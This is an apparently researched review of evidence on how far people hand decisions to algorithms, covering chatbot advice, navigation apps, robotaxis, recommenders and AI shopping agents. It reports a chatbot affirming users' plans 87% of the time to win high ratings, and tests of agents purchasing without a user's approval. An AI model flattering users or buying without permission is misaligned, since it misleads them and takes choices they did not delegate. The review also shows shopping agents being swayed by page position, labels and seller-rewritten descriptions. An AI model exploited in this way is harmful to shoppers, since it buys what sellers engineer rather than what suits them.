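Two other meta-analyses found less reluctance overall. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies and found that d averaged −0.15 and that acceptance of AI rose over time. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average of −0.21 across 440 effect sizes and argue that resistance is often an artefact of research methods.

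Such averages depend heavily on which tasks researchers study. In Li and colleagues' data, only 21 of the 287 effects concerned AI that participants considered more capable than humans. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, acceptance was 0.475 higher for such AI, about three times the overall reluctance. If more of the studies had used such AI, the average could therefore have been positive. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance was 0.335 lower when the AI carried out actions than when it only advised. People who readily take a chatbot's advice may thus hesitate to let an AI agent act on it.

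*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis in which people who had to accept or reject a recommendation generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little personal relevance. People who only evaluated the advice showed no significant preference between AI and humans. This suggests that aversion to AI advice is not mostly hypothetical, because if it were, people should become more willing to use AI when they have to act.

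Li and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. The average effect was −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, which is not a significant difference, but after adjustment acceptance was 0.266 lower for behaviour. Yet acceptance was 0.360 higher in studies that offered participants extra incentives, such as rewards for accuracy, as one would expect if people set aside their objections when accuracy is rewarded. Neither result is conclusive, because 280 of the 287 effects came from hypothetical scenarios, so most of the "behaviour" was a choice about an imagined situation.

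### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot can discuss someone's circumstances at length, which weakens the objection that algorithms ignore what makes each person different. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for 20-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some advice.

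Giving GPT-4o access to people's personal details and survey answers raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Among people who described their problem as very serious, 62% still reported following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes, although most of the problems in the study were fairly minor.

The 75.6% figure may overstate how many of these decisions people handed over to the chatbot. It comes from self-reports, and people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think researchers want. The study also didn't record what participants would have done without the chatbot. Someone who sleeps poorly and is advised to keep a regular bedtime may already have planned to try it. People who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it, which is some evidence against this explanation,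 but it is only a correlation.

Following the advice brought no measurable advantage over chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems reported slightly lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed advice reported greater improvements than those who had not, whether the advice was about personal problems or hobbies. They may have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

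People reject some of what chatbots suggest. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. A more direct test of scrutiny is to give people wrong answers and see whether they notice.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants in all. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

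In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

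Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". But the 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused mistakes. Participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are already tempted to give, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake without it.

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people made about 14 extra mistakes per 100 puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, they made about 27 extra mistakes per 100 of those. That is a large effect, but only about a third of the rate at which people followed wrong answers.

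In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people checked the chatbot's answers more carefully when they had a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without rewards or feedback, but still failed to reject more than half. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the researchers argue more broadly that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven puzzles cannot establish that.

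None of these chatbot experiments included a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people preferred AI. Maier, Wong and colleagues made that comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), with 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, they discussed the choice with either ChatGPT-5.5 or one of the advisers, or received no advice.

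Participants rated the AI far above the human advisers. The differences were d = 0.98 for rationality, 0.92 for trustworthiness, 0.91 for how convincing the advice was and 0.89 for its quality. But they planned to donate £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The differences between these amounts were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a difference of a few pounds.

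The advice itself helps explain why better ratings did not produce different decisions. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. Yet when the researchers prompted the model directly to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adapted to what the user seemed to want, affirming the user's plans 87% of the time, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants thought more highly of advisers who agreed with them, so a chatbot can get high ratings partly by leaving people's plans unchanged.

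The human advisers were other participants, not experts or friends, and wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had, although the main results were the same when Maier and colleagues counted only those people. The ratings show that people valued the AI's advice more than that of a stranger who wrote little, which is a lower standard than the advice of a friend or a professional.

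### From experiments to a whole population

Experiments can show whether advice changes a decision, which records of everyday use rarely can. But most don't show how often people seek an algorithm's advice, because the researchers decide when it appears. Shaw and Nave's first experiment is a partial exception, because participants chose whether to consult the chatbot. When it was set to be wrong, they consulted it on 52.8% of puzzles and followed it in 79.8% of those cases, so they adopted its answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. If people consulted a chatbot for only 2% of their everyday decisions and followed it equally often, they would adopt its answer in about 1.6% of all everyday decisions. The experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to ordinary life, where a chatbot isn't built into every decision.

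A preference for human advice is also a poor measure of how much people rely on algorithms overall. Zehnle and colleagues note that billions of people use AI every day, even though experiments often find that people resist it. Both can be true because experiments usually make human advice freely available, while in everyday life a human adviser may be expensive, unavailable or embarrassing to ask. For example, someone who would rather see a doctor may still ask a chatbot when the doctor's office is closed.

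Finally, participants in these experiments are usually told when advice comes from an algorithm, but much everyday software does not present its output as advice. A traveller who picks the first restaurant on a ranked list may never think about the algorithm that put it there, so any aversion to algorithms is unlikely to affect the choice.

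## How much route finding do people leave to navigation apps?

Before a driver sets off, a navigation app computes a few possible routes, ranks them and preselects one. It may switch to another on the way as traffic changes. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) notes that most apps offer several routes and favour the fastest by default, while Waze starts giving directions at once, and drivers who want an alternative have to look for it.

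The list of routes in a navigation app limits what a driver can choose. In a web survey by Pfleging and colleagues, which Samson and Sumi summarise, people most often considered speed when choosing a route. But when a prototype screen offered them several routes home from work, 49.1% chose the fuel-efficient one and 18.4% chose the fastest. Waze and Google Maps had no fuel-efficient option when Samson and Sumi did their study.

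*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes three ways of ranking routes. The simplest uses predicted travel time alone. The second adds hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The third learns from millions of recorded trips, adjusting the score of each stretch of road until the highest-scoring route tends to be the one that drivers took. But these drivers were using Google's navigation at the time, so some of the preferences it learns may reflect earlier suggestions that drivers accepted.

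Rerouting leaves drivers less time to compare options. In a survey by the British charity IAM RoadSmart, 42% of drivers said their sat-nav had moved them from main roads onto country lanes mid-journey (Road Safety GB, *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads*, 2026). That figure is the share of drivers who were rerouted this way over a year, so the share of journeys must be much smaller.

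### How often people use navigation

Nearly all drivers use navigation sometimes, but far fewer seem to use it on most trips. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, surveyed 1,601 UK drivers in 2026 and found that 91% used a sat-nav or navigation app. According to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*, 8% used one on every journey, 30% on most trips and 53% occasionally.

These answers give only a rough idea of the share of trips on which people use navigation apps. Suppose that "most" means 51–95% of a person's trips, that "occasionally" means 1–40%, and that everyone drives equally often. The lowest possible share is then 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.53 × 0.01, or 24%, and the highest is 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.53 × 0.40, or 58%.

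Visavadia (2026), in *Drivers ditch road signs for sat navs as young motorists struggle without technology*, reports on another British poll from the same year, in which 90% of motorists used navigation for most trips, compared with 38% in the RAC survey. The polls appeared months apart, so the difference probably comes from the questions or the samples. Visavadia also reports that 28% of drivers aged 25 to 34 use a sat-nav on every journey.

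Government surveys have better samples but less detail. The Department for Transport's *Transport and Technology* (2019) interviewed about 3,500 adults in England face to face in December 2018. Among smartphone users, 69% had used their phone for maps, navigation or sat-nav. That figure includes people finding their way on foot and doesn't show how often people used their phones this way.

People use navigation apps most on unfamiliar trips. In a survey by the University of Florida (2021), 78% of drivers who used apps did so for first-time trips, 74% for infrequent trips and 46% for their regular commute. But most driving is on familiar roads to familiar places, according to research by Bonsall and Parry reviewed in *Driving with Guidance* (2023). So even if almost everyone used an app in unfamiliar places, people could still make most trips without one.

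### How closely drivers follow the route

To measure how closely drivers follow a navigation app, researchers need a record of both the route it suggested and the route the driver took. They match the car's GPS positions to stretches of road and compare these with the stretches on the suggested route. They must also decide which suggestion to use, because an app computes a new route after a missed turn. A driver who follows the new route has complied with the latest suggestion but not the first.

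The result also depends on how close a match has to be. Two routes that have ten stretches each and share eight don't match exactly. A common measure of overlap divides the number of shared stretches by the number of distinct stretches across the two routes, which gives 8/12, or 67%.

The Google Maps study used both measures to compare its computed routes with the routes drivers took:

| Ranking method | Exact match | Overlap |
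|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 39% | 65% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 43% | 69% |
| Costs learned from trips | 50% | 72% |

These figures don't measure how often drivers followed the route on the screen, because the researchers computed the comparison routes afterwards, using fixed predictions of travel time. A driver could have followed the on-screen route exactly and still not matched the computed one.

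*The Analysis of drivers' compliance rate* comes closer to measuring how much route finding drivers leave to navigation systems, because its logs from those systems contain both the route provided and the route driven. The deviation rate ranged from 6% to 22% on weekdays and from 5% to 13% at weekends. Drivers complied more on shorter trips and in lighter traffic. They tended to deviate near the start of the trip on weekdays and near the end at weekends.

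Drivers' reports also suggest that they usually follow the app's route. In the University of Florida survey, 25% of app users said they followed the suggested route on every trip, and another 46% said they did so on 80–99% of trips. This fits with the RAC's finding that 89% of sat-nav users sometimes ignore directions, since a driver who ignored them once a month would count.

Samson and Sumi studied fewer drivers but collected much more detail about each trip. Their 17 participants, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, recorded 65 trips with a dashboard camera and captured the app's screen. The researchers traced the first recommended route and the route actually driven, then interviewed the drivers about each deviation. Drivers set out on a recommended route on 37 trips (57%) and on their regular route on the other 28. They chose the recommendation on 22 of 34 occasional trips but only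 15 of 31 commutes.

Even a driver who accepts a route may not follow all of it. Of the 65 trips, 12 had no deviation and 25 had just one, near the start or end, where drivers were often leaving a parking space or looking for one. Counting only the 12 as compliant makes compliance look very low. This strict test would exclude the other 25 even if the driver had followed the app at every major turn.

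Drivers often gave several reasons for leaving the recommended route. In 94% of cases they cited practicality, as when one driver avoided a toll road because the free road beside it was clear. In 34% they were reacting to something they saw on the road, such as a blocked street, and in 27% they considered the recommended road unsuitable, for example too narrow or badly lit. One woman sometimes ignored the app because she did not want to depend on it, a worry related to the effects of navigation apps on spatial memory.

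Some drivers kept the app on for the whole trip without intending to follow it. One took her regular route to work but left Waze open for traffic updates. Another did the same because he hoped Waze would learn his route, but after some months it still did not recommend that route first.

### What drivers would have done without the app

The counterfactual choice here is the route a driver would have taken without the app, which is not always the best one. Zhu and Levinson, whose work Samson and Sumi review, found from GPS records that commuters do not always take the shortest path. In follow-up work by Tang and colleagues, some drivers took a different route each day.

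*Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) proposes that commuters consider any route whose travel time is within a certain fraction of the shortest possible time. It tests this with travel records from Singapore, comparing how long each person's morning route would take on empty roads with the time for the fastest route. Someone who takes a 23-minute route when the fastest takes 20 has accepted 15% more time. Such a commuter might follow an app's suggestion to change route, or ignore it because the usual route is good enough. App users in the Florida survey wanted to save three to five minutes before they would change route, and one of Samson and Sumi's drivers wanted to save at least ten.

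In an invented example, a driver makes 100 trips to places they already know. The driver has the app open on 60 trips and follows its route on 50 of them. On 15 of those 50, the app's route differs from the driver's usual one.

- The app is in use on 60% of trips. This includes the 10 on which the driver ignores its route.
- The driver's route matches the app's on 50% of all trips, or 83% of trips with the app open. This includes 35 trips on which the driver would probably have gone the same way anyway.
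- The app appears to change the route on 15% of trips.

None of these figures is necessarily the delegation share, because a driver may accept the usual route without checking it, or compare all the options before accepting a new one. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 50% of the trips, and only evidence about how the driver chose each route would narrow that range.

The usual route is also an imperfect guide to what a driver would have done without the app, since the driver might have heard about a closed road on the radio. Trips to new places have no usual route, and most of Samson and Sumi's participants followed the app completely on them. Without an app, people would have used a paper map, road signs or a friend's directions, though some might have stayed at home. The University of Exeter's *How GPS helps older drivers stay on the roads* describes a study of 895 UK drivers over 65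 in which those who used GPS tended to drive more often. GPS may make some trips possible, or people who drive more may just have more use for it.

Drivers can't easily judge how long the other route would have taken. In the RAC survey, 84% of those who went against their sat-nav said it paid off. In Samson and Sumi's study, trips with deviations took 3.1 minutes longer on average than the app's estimate for its own route, yet none of the drivers thought they had lost time. But the differences varied too much between trips to show that deviating slowed people down, and the app's estimates may have been too optimistic.

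### When many drivers get the same guidance

A route that is fastest for one driver can become slow if everyone takes it. Suppose 100 cars must cross a town. The ring road always takes 60 minutes, while the direct road takes 0.6 minutes for each car on it. An app that gives each driver the fastest route will keep sending cars down the direct road until it also takes 60 minutes. If half the cars used each road, the direct road would take 30 minutes and the average trip 45. Researchers call the ratio between the two averages, here 60/45 or 1.33, the price of anarchy. In this example, drivers who stuck to the ring road out of habit would save the others time.

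*An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) simulated traffic on New York City's road network. When each vehicle took its own shortest path, heavy traffic built up in the central areas. When a system called CityNav coordinated the routes, traffic spread more evenly and the worst congestion eased. The simulation probably exaggerates the harm done by real apps, which would divert some cars once the centre slowed down.

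Diverting cars creates its own problems. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes how widely used navigation apps send through traffic into residential streets, where it brings noise and pollution, wears out roads and can endanger children near schools. Drivers' use of these apps can therefore affect people who never open one. An article in Discover suggests that apps could reward drivers for taking longer routes that avoid congestion. These drivers would give up some of their own time to shorten other people's trips.

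### Driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi hands over the driving as well as the route. Waymo, which runs such taxis, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This was a record for the state and 50% more than a year earlier.

Waymo's rides are still a tiny share of all travel. San Francisco and Los Angeles have about 4.7 million residents between them. If each resident makes two or three trips a day by any means, and all of Waymo's California rides take place in these two cities, the rides make up about 0.4–0.5% of trips there. At the same number of trips per person, the share across California's 39 million people is 0.04–0.07%. Counting passengers instead of rides would raise these shares somewhat, and including visitors' trips would lower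 them.

Robotaxis' share looks far larger when they are compared only with other ride-hailing services. The research firm YipitData estimated that they took 15% of the value of ride-hailing orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Counting miles driven would also exaggerate how much travel people hand over, because 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California from July to September had no rider aboard. The cars also relied on some human help, which Waymo's remote staff gave about four times per 100 rides.

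Many of these passengers might not have driven themselves anyway. When the Department for Transport asked 511 recent Uber users in England in 2018 how they would otherwise have made their last trip, 39% named another kind of taxi and 36% public transport. If Waymo's passengers are similar, most of its rides replace the work of a taxi, bus or train driver rather than the passenger's own driving.

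## How much of what people buy, watch and read is chosen by recommendation systems?

An online shop or video site may have millions of items, and a recommendation system, or recommender, is the software that selects the few each visitor sees. Large recommenders usually work in three steps. In candidate selection, a fast, rough method cuts the catalogue to perhaps a few hundred items, such as those chosen by people with similar histories. In ranking, a slower model scores each candidate by how likely the person is to click on it, buy it or keep watching. In placement, the site arranges the top candidates on the screen.

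Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes how one algorithm selects and orders the rows of its homepage, while others order the titles within each row. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports that most subscribers who use the recommendations pick from the first five titles in the first five rows. These subscribers make the final choice, but from 25 titles that the software has picked out, less than 1% of the catalogue.

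TikTok predicts which short video a viewer will most want to see next and plays it. The viewer can only watch or move on, so the recommendation is closer to a default than to a list of suggestions.

### Where the company figures came from

People still cite three old figures as proof of how much recommendation systems choose: 35% of purchases on Amazon, 75% or 80% of viewing on Netflix, and 70% of viewing on YouTube.

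The 35% figure for Amazon appears in *How retailers can keep up with consumers* (MacKenzie, Meyer and Noble, 2013), an article from the consulting firm McKinsey that also gives the 75% figure for Netflix. The article gives no source for either number and doesn't explain when a purchase "comes from" a recommendation. It could mean a purchase straight after a click on a recommendation, or any purchase of an item that Amazon had recommended at some point. Other articles repeat the numbers, including *How valuable are online product recommendations?* (Alsup, 2018). A page from Harvard cites McKinsey for the claim that recommendations produced 35% of Amazon's revenue in 2015, two years after the article came out. The page also changes a share of purchases to a share of revenue, which would be different if recommended items are cheaper or more expensive than the rest.

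Netflix's engineers published the 75% figure on the company's blog in 2012. In 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, two Netflix executives, put the share at about 80% of hours streamed and attributed the rest to search. Their method seems to count everything people didn't search for as recommended, including the next episode of a series they were already watching. Aridor and colleagues still apply the 80% to the 97 billion hours subscribers watched in the first half of 2026.

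The YouTube figure comes from Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, who said at a trade show in January 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time. Measuring time gives a long video more weight than a short one, even though each may have involved one choice.

All three are historical figures from companies or consultants, and none of them shows what people would have bought or watched without the recommendations.

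### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Suppose someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a hat listed under "Customers who bought this also bought". A count of clicks from recommendations would include this one, even if the shopper already wanted a hat and would have searched for one next. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call a click that would have happened anyway a convenience click, to distinguish it from a causal click, which would not have happened without the recommendation. Convenience clicks are probably common, because recommenders suggest items that the same people tend to want.

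Sharma and colleagues studied 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014 and found that about 30% came through recommendations. The share was just under 30% for books and more than half for shoes and clothing. The data came from the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a browser toolbar. A code in each web address showed whether the visitor had come from a search, a recommendation or somewhere else.

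To find out how many of these clicks the recommendations caused, the researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly jumped while demand for the products recommended beside it stayed steady. On such days, more people see the recommendations for reasons unrelated to the recommended products. If clicks on those products also rise, the recommendations probably caused the increase.

Some jumps don't meet this condition. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, viewers may also have become interested in his older books and looked them up even without Amazon's recommendation. The researchers dropped a jump if direct visits to any recommended product varied over the week by more than 30% of the jump's size. They also required each jump to reach at least five times the product's usual traffic, with visits from at least ten people. About 4,300 jumps remained.

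Suppose a product page normally gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks.

- Causal click rate = extra clicks / extra visits = 30 / 1,000 = 3%.
- Largest possible causal share of normal clicks = (causal click rate × normal visits) / normal clicks = (0.03 × 100) / 12 = 25%.

The recommendation caused at most 3 of the usual 12 clicks, so at least 9 would have happened anyway. In the actual results, the causal click rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them. If the same proportion holds for all of Amazon's recommendations, they caused about 8% of visits to product pages, far less than the 30% estimated by counting all clicks on them.

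A randomised experiment by Belluf and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues review, suggests an effect of similar size. For one month in 2012, a Latin American shopping site hid recommendations from some of 600,000 users. Those who saw recommendations viewed 5–9% more pages than those who didn't.

The 75% estimate assumes that people who arrive during a jump respond to recommendations much as other visitors do. If they were mostly bargain hunters who wanted one discounted item, they would click on fewer recommendations than other visitors, and the method would underestimate the recommender's effect. Sharma and colleagues checked the prices of 30 products and found no noticeable change on the day of the jump. Leaving out the holiday season didn't change the results. But e-books and popular products were overrepresented, and the study covered only one kind of recommendation, shown identically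 to every visitor. It also counted page views rather than purchases, which the toolbar could not reliably identify.

The 8% figure also covers only what recommendations added to the rest of the site, which includes search. Sharma and colleagues treat a visit through Amazon's search as a direct visit, but an algorithm ranks search results too. Without recommendations, a shopper who searched for a hat would still have chosen from a list that Amazon had put in order. Amazon's ranking as a whole may therefore influence far more of what people buy than its recommendations alone do.

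### What better recommendations add on Netflix

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix used simpler recommendations. In their model, the chance that a subscriber watches a title depends on how well it fits the person's viewing history, plus a bonus if it appears on the homepage. The bonus depends on the title and its place on the page. They separated taste from the bonus using random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations to learn how subscribers respond.

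Researchers fitted a model of viewing to data from about two million US Netflix subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. They then compared its predictions with the results of an experiment in which Netflix showed people more of some kinds of titles and fewer of others. The experiment had eight groups of about a million people each. The predicted and actual shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86.

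| If Netflix recommended | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Titles chosen by a 2015-style personalised algorithm | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles to everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement is the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. It stays the same when a recommendation leads someone to watch a different film, so the 16% in the last row is not the share of choices that recommendations settle. The concentration column shows that what people watch can change much more than how often they watch. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which is 0.1 if ten titles have equal shares and 0.5 if two do. With only popular titles on the homepage, subscribers would still watch on most of the days they do now, but their viewing would be concentrated on far fewer titles.

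The model also separates taste from influence for individual titles. Putting a title on the homepage of an average subscriber roughly triples the chance that the person watches it. But Netflix shows titles to people who are likely to want them, and these people are much more likely to watch than an average subscriber who doesn't see the title. Existing taste explains 51.3% of that difference, 6.8% comes from the effect that showing the title would have on anyone, and the other 41.9% comes from the stronger response of the people Netflix selects. As with Amazon's clicks, attributing all viewing of recommended titles to the recommender would overstate its influence, because people's tastes would have produced a good deal of that viewing anyway.

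These estimates come from people who worked for Netflix, most of whom hold a financial stake in it. The estimates may still be too low, because the simulation assumes that subscribers would trust random recommendations as much as they trust the current ones. In practice, subscribers would probably learn to ignore random recommendations. The simulation also doesn't include a homepage without recommendations, so it measures the value of good recommendations over bad ones.

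Aridor and colleagues report an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the algorithms in use at the start, while the other received every update. The updates raised viewing time by 0.37% and the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title by 0.5%. This measure of recommended viewing is stricter than the one behind the 80% figure because it separates recommendations from searches, saved titles and series already in progress. The gains are small, but they reflect only two months of changes to a system that Netflix had already been improving for two decades.

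Recent evidence on reading is scarcer. Zielnicki and colleagues cite earlier studies of Google News and another news site, in which people read more when recommendations were personalised.

### Friends and strangers in social media feeds

Facebook and Instagram used to show people mostly what their friends had posted. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case against the apps' owner, a U.S. district court found that Americans now spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram viewing content from friends. The figures come from internal Meta documents of January 2025. Over the previous two years, friends' share of viewing time had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

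The remaining 83% and 93% include both recommended posts and posts from accounts that people chose to follow, such as a newspaper or a singer. Reels, Meta's short videos, give a safer minimum because an algorithm recommends them from accounts the viewer does not follow. Reels take up most of the time that Americans spend on Instagram, so recommended posts account for between 50% and 93% of it. On Facebook, Reels are the most-used feature, but the ruling doesn't give their share of time. On TikTok, people spend more than 70% of their time on the "For You" feed, which an algorithm assembles.

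Meta withheld Reels from a control group of Instagram users. Users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app, so nearly a third of their time there (0.48 / 1.48) was time they would not otherwise have spent on Instagram. The experiment doesn't isolate the recommender's effect, because Reels also introduced a new video format. In another test, Meta raised or lowered the amount of friends' content in Facebook feeds by 20%, and the time people spent there hardly changed.

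Users tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave more weight to their behaviour and concluded that they are drawn to videos picked for them. But people can watch for longer than they meant to, so time spent is weak evidence of what they would choose on reflection. People also now post less in public and send more private messages, which leaves fewer friends' posts to show, so the decline in those posts doesn't simply reflect users handing over a choice. Meta also stood to benefit from evidence that its apps had become more like TikTok, because it was arguing that the two companies compete.

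Hours of viewing also don't show how many selections an algorithm makes. Someone who watches a two-hour film accepts at most one recommendation, while someone who spends the same time on 30-second videos accepts 240. Counting items instead of hours would therefore make social media a much larger share of everyday delegation.

### Four stages of shopping with AI

Someone who needs a vacuum cleaner can ask a chatbot which one to buy, follow its link to a shop, pay inside the chat, or let an AI agent buy one without asking for approval. At each stage the shopper hands over more of the purchase, and there is less evidence about the later stages.

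| Stage | Latest evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot | Surveys report growing use for product research | People's own reports |
| Arriving at a shop from an AI service | Traffic to US retail sites up 91% in a year | Growth in visits |
| Buying or booking inside a chatbot | 190,000 diners booked through ChatGPT in September 2026 | People seated, for one restaurant service |
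| Letting an agent buy without approval | No public count seems to exist | Surveys measure only willingness |

The figure of 91% growth in visits from AI services comes from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe, a software company, analyses actual visits to US shopping sites instead of relying on what people say they do. But the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out what share of visits comes from AI services. If they had supplied 1% of a shop's visits a year earlier and its total stayed the same, their share would now be 1.9%; if they had supplied 10%, it would be about 19%. Rijo's *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%* (2026) reports that Adobe had expected AI-referred visits to rise by 130% over the holiday season.

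A visit that comes through a chatbot link is also only weak evidence that the shopper delegated the decision, because the chatbot may have chosen the product or only supplied the link. The same is true of the restaurant bookings made through ChatGPT.

For the first stage, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) cites consumer surveys by the bank Morgan Stanley and a report by the software company Salesforce in which 75% of retailers said that AI agents would be essential by 2026. That figure measures what retailers expected, not how many customers use agents. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, but the count of restaurant bookings covers a single service and includes no goods.

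The closest we have to a record of how often AI makes purchases without a person's approval is the study, described earlier, of consumers' conversations about money. The AI almost never executed a financial decision in those conversations, but they did not cover dedicated shopping agents.

Better records would show where each agent stopped. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a test of shopping agents, divides the process into recommending a product, shortlisting it, adding it to the cart, going to checkout and purchasing. In one version, the agent is told that the user has delegated the purchase and doesn't want to be disturbed. A second, cheaper model then reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If these don't justify a purchase, the system makes the agent ask for confirmation. A shop that logged the same steps, and whether a person approved the last one, could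 count unapproved purchases directly.

### How AI agents choose products

When shoppers let an AI agent buy for them, the agent's judgment replaces theirs, so it matters how agents choose. Allouah and colleagues tested this with a mock online shop that displayed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. An AI model saw the page and had to buy one product for a customer who had stated no preferences. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels 500 times for each of eight kinds of product. Their main experiments used three models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

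They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score U by adding up the effects of its features. The chance that the agent picks product j is then

exp(U of product j) / sum of exp(U) over all eight products

If the eight products were identical and position didn't matter, each would have a chance of 12.5%. The researchers' estimates imply very different chances:

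| Agent | Most favoured position | Chance there | Least favoured position | Chance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three agents favoured products in the top row but differed on the columns. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but an increase of only about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and order still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

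The shop's labels also affected the choice. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised the chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. A shopper who delegates to an agent may still be following the shop's algorithm, because the shop controls the order and labels that the agent sees.

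The agents generally favoured cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews, but they sometimes missed small differences. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Both almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand.

The choice of agent also affected which brands sold. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, compared with about 25% for each of the other two models, and some stapler brands were never picked. If millions of people used the same agent without stating their preferences, their purchases could become more alike than their tastes are.

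Sellers can exploit these patterns. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

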